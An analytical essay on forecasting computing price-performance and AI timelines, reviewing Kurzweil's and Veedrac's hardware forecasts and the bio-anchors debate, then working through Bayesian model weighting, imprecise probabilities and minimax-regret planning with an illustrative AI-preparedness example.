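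Optimists have also been wrong. The industry's forecast of 10-gigahertz processors was too high by a factor of about three because it extended a trend in clock speed that depended on falling voltages.

Kurzweil's central hardware forecast missed by much more. In his 2005 book, he projected that $1,000 would buy about $10^{16}$ operations per second in 2023. The best hardware in his own later data fell short by a factor of about 100, according to the review *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025). His 2025 figure is equivalent to $5\times10^{14}$ operations per second for $1,000. At one doubling every 1.7 years, hardware would reach his target around 2032, nine years late.

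Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an 18-year forecast a typical error of 5-fold for a technology as steady as transistors and 15-fold for one as erratic as DRAM. That 100-fold miss is therefore between 1.7 and 2.7 standard deviations, which is bad but not extraordinary. The more basic mistakes were to give a single figure for a date so far away and to assume that growth would keep accelerating.

*Halfway to the Singularity* may err in the other direction. It gives $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second for $1,000 as the most likely outcome for 2045, while Kurzweil forecasts $10^{26}$. Starting from Kurzweil's figure for 2025, that would be only a 2- to 20-fold improvement in twenty years. If hardware kept improving at the recent pace of AI chips, it would gain that much within about seven years.

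Volunteers on LessWrong have scored Kurzweil's wider predictions. Of 172 claims he made in 1999 about 2009, they judged 42 percent true, 46 percent false and the rest too vague to assess. Kurzweil himself rated 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 as correct, so the result depends greatly on who grades the predictions. Of 105 claims about 2019, the volunteers judged 24 percent true and 67 percent false.

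Many of Kurzweil's predictions that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, so he often got the direction of change right but expected it too soon. Predicting the direction is an achievement, but it is little help to someone deciding when to build a factory. The later successes also do not support his claims about speed, because a prediction with no deadline can only change from false to true.

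In a more recent forecast, from 2021, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that transistors had been improving more steadily than people thought and that AI hardware had a lot of room to grow. Veedrac's review of that forecast, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, finds that the densest chips on sale had become only about 35 percent denser. At that pace, density would take more than ten years to double, although the comparison came just before the first 2 nm products. Veedrac admits underestimating how severely the stall in SRAM scaling would hold chips back.

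AI processors improved so fast that Veedrac could no longer tell how much of the gain came from transistors. The optimistic conclusion held up better than the argument for it. The industry roadmap also moved its projected date for lines with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033, partly because advanced packaging and power wiring on the back of the chip have made finer lines less urgent. Veedrac leaves open whether the delay means progress has stalled or engineers keep finding easier improvements.

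Veedrac also concludes that having ten possible solutions to a problem helps less than it seems to, because new nanotechnologies rarely succeed. Memory makers, for example, are pursuing a three-dimensional form of ordinary DRAM, while several more exotic kinds of memory now get little attention. This usefully corrects the argument that some new paradigm is bound to arrive because there are so many candidates.

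### From a hardware trend to a date for AI

Forecasting AI from hardware trends requires an estimate of how much hardware AI needs. Many forecasters have estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extended a hardware trend until machines can match it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that this method never works.

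Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers use energy differently from brains. They also use calculations differently, so the number of calculations in a brain is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive. The number an AI system needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence, and a better understanding might let them use a modest computer instead of an enormous one.

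The target of the criticism was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra combined several biology-based estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute, the report gave a 10 percent chance of such a system by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052.

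Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied AI forecasting, argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that AI progress depends on computing power, human research and time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so hardware accounts for more of the change. More computing also helps researchers find better algorithms. Shulman thinks forecasters should model all three inputs but give computing the most attention.

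Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, objected that a steady supply of researchers still produces a growing stock of algorithms. No plausible amount of hardware would let a simple chatbot from the 1960s compete with a modern language model. Shulman answered that running old and new programs on old and new machines can separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms.

Chess provides such an experiment, but the result depends on what is compared. Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that tournament with about one-fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware seems more important by this measure, but software seems essential when the goal is to match the standard of 2015, which the old program could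 not reach on any practical amount of hardware. Hardware and software multiply each other's effect, so no single percentage can describe how much each contributed.

Christiano also asked what other method had done better. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imagined Hans Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Christiano considers that unfair, because Moravec's 1988 book predicted that the necessary hardware would be available before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer and in 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer. Moravec put the requirement at 10 trillion operations per second. By Kurzweil's 2025 figure, $1,000 now buys about 50 times that much, at least in low-precision arithmetic. The hardware forecast was good, but no one could tell from it what programs would do with the hardware.

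Cotra's forecast has fared similarly. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) concludes that most of its disputed assumptions proved correct but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. According to a passage from his review quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar came close. Algorithms, however, improved much faster than expected, at about 200 percent a year. This supports Shulman's view that tracking hardware is useful and Yudkowsky's warning that deriving a date from it is dangerous. Underestimating algorithmic progress made the forecast too late, so uncertainty about software is no reason to assume that AI will take longer.

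That uncertainty matters less when computing power grows faster. A 1,000-fold error in the estimate of how much computation AI needs moves the forecast date by 20 years if computing power doubles every two years, but by less than two and a half years if effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year, as it has recently. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that better software could change the requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which would move the date by at least 16 years even at the recent pace. Shulman's approach therefore gives a fairly narrow range of dates only if the requirement is known to within a few orders of magnitude and the present growth continues until the requirement is met.

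## Weighing the views under deep uncertainty

Past trends, physical limits and costs are consistent with several contradictory models of computing progress, so a forecaster has to work with more than one. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls this deep uncertainty, which it defines as a situation where analysts do not know, or the people involved in a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to use in it or how to value the possible outcomes.

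A car insurer faces ordinary risk rather than deep uncertainty. It can't tell which drivers will crash, but it knows from past claims roughly how many will, and it can set prices accordingly. Farmer and Lafond's error formula treats technology costs in much the same way, but it assumes a constant average rate of improvement, and the three views disagree about that assumption.

Probabilities for advanced AI are even less firm. Rewording a survey question can shift experts' predicted dates for the same milestone by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They add that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still make different decisions because they weigh security against innovation differently.

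### Three growth rates and their averages

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much more computation a dollar spent on AI chips will buy in ten years. The forecaster gives each view a growth rate and a weight, which is the probability that the rate is right. The weights are illustrative.

| Scenario | View | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
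| Slow | Computing is running into limits | 1.15-fold | 5.0 years | 4-fold | 0.4 |
| Middle | Growth continues from other sources | 1.4-fold | 2.1 years | 29-fold | 0.5 |
| Fast | Accelerating change is a law | 2-fold | 1.0 year | 1,024-fold | 0.1 |

The middle rate is slightly slower than the recent rate for AI chips, whose price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. The fast rate holds constant the rate Kurzweil reported for 2001.

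The median is 29-fold, because the forecaster gives a probability of at least one half to growth of that much or less, and also to growth of that much or more. The mean is

$$0.4 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 29 + 0.1 \times 1{,}024 \approx 118$$

The fast scenario contributes 102 of the 118, although the forecaster thinks it is 90% likely to be wrong. No scenario predicts a figure close to 118.

The median isn't reliable either. If the slow scenario's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.51 and the middle scenario's weight falls by the same amount, the median drops from 29 to 4, while the mean barely changes. If the fast scenario's weight instead rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the mean jumps to 218 and the median stays at 29.

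Averaging dates instead of amounts of growth reverses the distortion. A 29-fold improvement takes about 24 years in the slow scenario, 10 in the middle one and 5 in the fast one. The mean is 15 years, and most of it comes from the slow scenario. The same forecaster can therefore seem optimistic when reporting average growth and pessimistic when reporting an average date.

Which average to use depends on the decision. A company that earns the same amount from every calculation should use the mean growth. A laboratory whose models improve by about the same amount with each doubling should average the number of doublings, which gives 4.2, or 19-fold growth. For anyone else, the three numbers and their weights are more useful than either average.

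### Weighting the models by probability

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster can update the weights with Bayes' rule. The likelihood $L_i$ is the probability of the evidence if scenario $i$ is right. The forecaster multiplies each weight $w_i$ by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

In Farmer and Lafond's model, with typical yearly shocks of 0.2, the probability that price-performance less than doubles over the next three years is 0.79 in the slow scenario, 0.18 in the middle one and 0.00003 in the fast one. The forecaster rounds the first two to 0.8 and 0.2 but raises the third to 0.02. The model's third figure is too extreme because progress in chips comes in jumps, as the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips showed, and three slow years could precede a large jump.

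| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.758 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.237 |
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

For the ten years after the observation, the median falls from 29-fold to 4-fold and the mean from 118-fold to 15-fold. But the new mean depends heavily on the 0.02 likelihood, which the forecaster had to guess. If that likelihood were 0.00003, the mean would be 10-fold, and if it were 0.1, the mean would be 34-fold. The median would be 4-fold in every case.

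The method also assumes that one of the models is true. Suppose price-performance really grows 1.25-fold a year, or about 9-fold in ten years. None of the three scenarios has that rate, but the slow one comes closest, so with enough data its weight approaches one and the ten-year forecast settles at 4-fold growth. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call the standard procedure flawed in such cases. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* adds that the closest model can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

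Yao and colleagues propose stacking, which chooses the weights whose combined forecast best predicts each past observation from the others. In the example, stacking would give about 0.6 to the slow scenario and 0.4 to the middle one, for an average growth rate of 1.24-fold a year, which is very close to the true rate. But no mixture of the three scenarios could represent a complete halt, and scoring ten-year forecasts would take many decades of data. The flaw in ordinary weighting also takes a long time to matter here, because with yearly shocks of 0.2, the slow scenario would typically need about 65 years of data to reach a weight of 0.99.

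Lempert and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody knows the likelihood of a radical invention or political upheaval that could decide the outcome. Experts consistently underestimate how often events will surprise them. When a decision involves many people, each side can also choose the probabilities that support the policy it already prefers.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI risk. They argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and individual estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection is much weaker for computing hardware, because forecasters can compare it with the cost records of dozens of other technologies.

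### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

Bayes' rule cannot correct a forecaster who starts out certain. Suppose somebody treats accelerating change as an axiom and gives the fast scenario a weight of 1 and the others 0. After three years in which price-performance less than doubles, the new weight of the fast scenario is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.02}{0 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.02} = 1$$

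The evidence was forty times as likely in the slow scenario, but a forecaster who gave that scenario a probability of zero would keep it at zero after seeing the evidence, and after any further disappointment. Statisticians therefore advise against giving any factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This is known as Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A forecaster who gave the slow scenario a probability of even 0.001 could raise it in response to the evidence.

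The claim that exponentials always end is also untestable without a date, because its defenders can explain any further growth by saying that the end comes later. The claim may well be true, since matter and energy are finite, but it is compatible with all three scenarios. Even the fast one uses only 10 of the roughly 116 doublings between today's computers and Lloyd's ultimate limit. The claim therefore gives forecasters no reason to prefer one scenario to another for the next ten years.

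Adding dates makes the claim that growth will end testable. If a forecaster thinks growth is equally likely to end in each of the next ten decades, the chance that it ends in the first is 10 percent. If growth continues, the chance rises to one in nine for the second decade and one in two by the ninth. A forecaster who divided the probability between only the next two decades would be proved wrong much sooner if growth continued, and comparing the two forecasts would be informative. The optimistic claim that a new computing paradigm always arrives needs dates for the same reason.

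### Keeping a range of probabilities

If the evidence doesn't justify a precise weight, a forecaster can use a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a formal version, which represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions. When evidence arrives, the forecaster updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, and the updated set represents their new beliefs.

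In the example, the committee's weights for the fast scenario might range from 0.02 to 0.20, with the rest split between the slow and middle scenarios in the original ratio of 4 to 5. Mean growth over ten years is then between 38-fold and 219-fold. After the three slow years, the fast scenario's weight is between 0.001 and 0.011, and mean growth is between 11-fold and 21-fold. The answer still depends on opinion, but the evidence has made the range much narrower.

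Evidence cannot narrow the range of a forecaster who claims total ignorance. If the weight of the fast scenario can be anything from 0 to 1, its odds run from zero to infinity, and they still do after evidence multiplies them by a finite number. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A slightly narrower range avoids it. If the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, three independent observations, each ten times more likely if the fast scenario is wrong, lower the upper end to 0.09. Seamus Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of such ranges.

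New evidence can also make a range wider. Roger White's coin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, can be adapted to the example. Someone who knows the future takes a fair coin and writes whichever is true, "fast is right" or "fast is wrong", on the heads side and the false statement on the tails side. Paint hides which side is which. The coin is tossed and lands showing "fast is right". Before the toss, every committee member gave heads a probability of one half. Now they know the coin landed heads if and only if the fast scenario is right, so their probabilities for heads run from 0.02 to 0.20.

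White considers this a defect, because the toss seems to give no evidence about whether the coin landed heads. Defenders reasonably reply that each committee member has reasoned correctly, and that members who disagreed about the scenario should now also disagree about the coin. Forecasters face the same problem whenever the meaning of new data depends on which view is right. For example, a year of heavy spending on factories could mean that chips are about to get cheaper or that each improvement now costs more.

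The most influential objection, from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), concerns decisions. Elga imagines two bets offered one right after the other. The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But for a person whose probability for the claim runs from 10 to 80 percent, the expected value of the first bet runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and the expected value of the second runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Because each range includes both gains and losses, the person may refuse both bets and give up a certain $5.

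A person could avoid this by always betting on the midpoint, here 45 percent, but Elga points out that this restores the false precision the range was meant to avoid. He concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities. Other philosophers have since found a decision rule that keeps the range and still forbids refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged, although the rule gives odd results in other problems. A forecaster can therefore keep a range but should judge linked decisions together. If a company separately considers a long-term chip contract and a hedge against falling chip prices, it could turn down both, even if taking both would guarantee a profit.

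### Seeking plans that do tolerably well in every scenario

Lempert and colleagues suggest starting from the decision instead of the forecast. In their method, robust decision making, analysts test proposed plans by computer against hundreds to millions of scenarios. They look for the scenarios in which a plan fails, change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in none of them.

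They measure this by regret, an idea from the statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of plan $j$ in future $f$ is the difference between its performance and that of the best plan for that future:

$$\text{Regret}(j,f) = \max_{j'}\,\text{Performance}(j',f) - \text{Performance}(j,f)$$

When performance is measured as a cost, a plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

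A hypothetical planner must decide when to prepare for advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. For simplicity, the planner assumes that faster hardware brings such AI sooner, around 2030 in the fast scenario and around 2050 in the slow one, though better algorithms could make this assumption wrong. The table gives invented total costs in billions of dollars, including the harm from being unprepared, with the regret in brackets.

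| Plan | Slow | Middle | Fast | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | 12 (10) | 10 (2) | 10 (0) | 10 | 10.8 |
| Build in stages | 4 (2) | 8 (0) | 30 (20) | 20 | 8.6 |
| Build in stages, with emergency measures ready | 5 (3) | 9 (1) | 16 (6) | 6 | 8.1 |
| Wait | 2 (0) | 30 (22) | 100 (90) | 90 | 25.8 |

The full programme is expensive in the slow scenario because the planner has to redo rules written too early. Sarma and colleagues warn that the harms of premature regulation are easy to overlook. It can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also point out that, taken to extremes, the danger of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of spending.

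Without the third plan, expected cost and minimax regret lead to different choices. Building in stages has the lowest expected cost at the original weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, but the full programme has the smallest maximum regret. Robust decision making involves finding the conditions in which the staged plan fails. It fails in the fast scenario, in which advanced AI arrives before the later stages are ready. Adding measures that can take effect at short notice costs $1 billion in the other scenarios and saves $14 billion in that one. The revised plan is the best by both criteria. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends that AI developers have safety measures they can apply whenever needed, because advanced AI could plausibly arrive at a wide range of dates.

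The table also shows how much agreement on probabilities the planner needs. If the slow and middle scenarios keep their 4-to-5 ratio, the full programme beats the original staged plan only when the fast scenario has a probability above 19 percent. Committee members whose estimates range from 2 to 20 percent would disagree about which of those two is better. But the full programme beats the revised plan only above 38 percent, so every member would prefer the revised plan. The emergency measures are worth their cost only if the fast scenario has a probability above about 7 percent, so the most sceptical members would prefer to omit them. Even at 2 percent, however, the measures add only about $0.7 billion to the expected cost. People who disagree about the forecast could still agree on the revised plan if the sceptics accept that extra cost as insurance.

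Real plans can also appeal to people with different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, also favour more expertise in government, along with early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They call such measures "no regret" policies, though even these would leave a small regret if nothing happens, because they cost money.

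Savage knew that minimax regret can give unreasonable results, as Lempert and colleagues note. It ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely disaster can determine which plan is chosen. Even if the fast scenario had a one-in-a-million chance, the rule would still select the full programme over the original staged plan. If the planner left that scenario out, the staged plan would win, with a largest regret of 2 instead of 10. Choosing scenarios therefore partly replaces choosing probabilities, and leaving a scenario out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

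Lempert and colleagues accept that their method's main weakness is the risk of considering too narrow a set of scenarios, and they would rather include some impossible ones than miss one that matters. If the planner applies minimax regret mechanically, this gives unlikely disasters even more influence over the choice of plan. They therefore recommend reporting the futures in which the chosen plan does badly, so that people can judge whether those futures deserve so much influence. This requires a judgment about probability, but only a rough one about a few scenarios. They also warn that decision makers sometimes use flexibility as an excuse to put off hard choices, which would undermine a staged plan because it depends on the planner being willing to start the next stage.

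### Indicators to watch

An adaptive plan needs indicators. In the example, the most direct indicator is the price-performance of AI chips, measured in constant dollars and at a fixed numerical precision. A growth rate halfway between two scenarios on a logarithmic scale favours neither, so the dividing line is a doubling time of about 2.9 years between the slow and middle scenarios, and about 1.3 years between the middle and fast scenarios.

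| Indicator | Recent state | Change that favours the slow scenario | Change that favours faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | Doubles every 1.7 years, adjusted for bits | Doubling time stays above 2.9 years | Below 2.9 years favours middle; below 1.3 favours fast |
| Cost per transistor in the newest processes | Flat or rising | It keeps rising after the AI shortage ends | It falls in constant dollars: middle |
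| Energy efficiency of AI chips at full load | Doubles every 2.8 years | Doubling time lengthens | Doubling time shortens: middle |
| Memory prices | Up about fivefold in a year | They stay high after new factories open | They return to their old decline: middle |
| New hardware technology for general computing | None cheaper than silicon, even in a niche | Still none by the mid-2030s | One is cheaper in a niche and improves faster than silicon: fast |

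A forecaster should not treat these indicators as independent, because one successful generation of chips could improve price-performance, energy efficiency and cost per transistor at once. If each improvement favoured the middle scenario over the slow one by 4 to 1, multiplying the three ratios would give 64 to 1. But if all three improvements had the same cause, the correct combined ratio could be little more than 4 to 1.

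If the total computing power sold each quarter rises because buyers spend more, these weights should hardly change. Faster progress in AI algorithms shouldn't change them directly either, but it should lead the planner to expect advanced AI sooner in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reconsider long timelines if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. If AI progress slows while hardware keeps improving, the planner should expect advanced AI later.

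They advise against tying such thresholds to automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Reaching a threshold can instead commit the planner to a review within a fixed time, with the emergency measures ready if the planner then decides they are needed.
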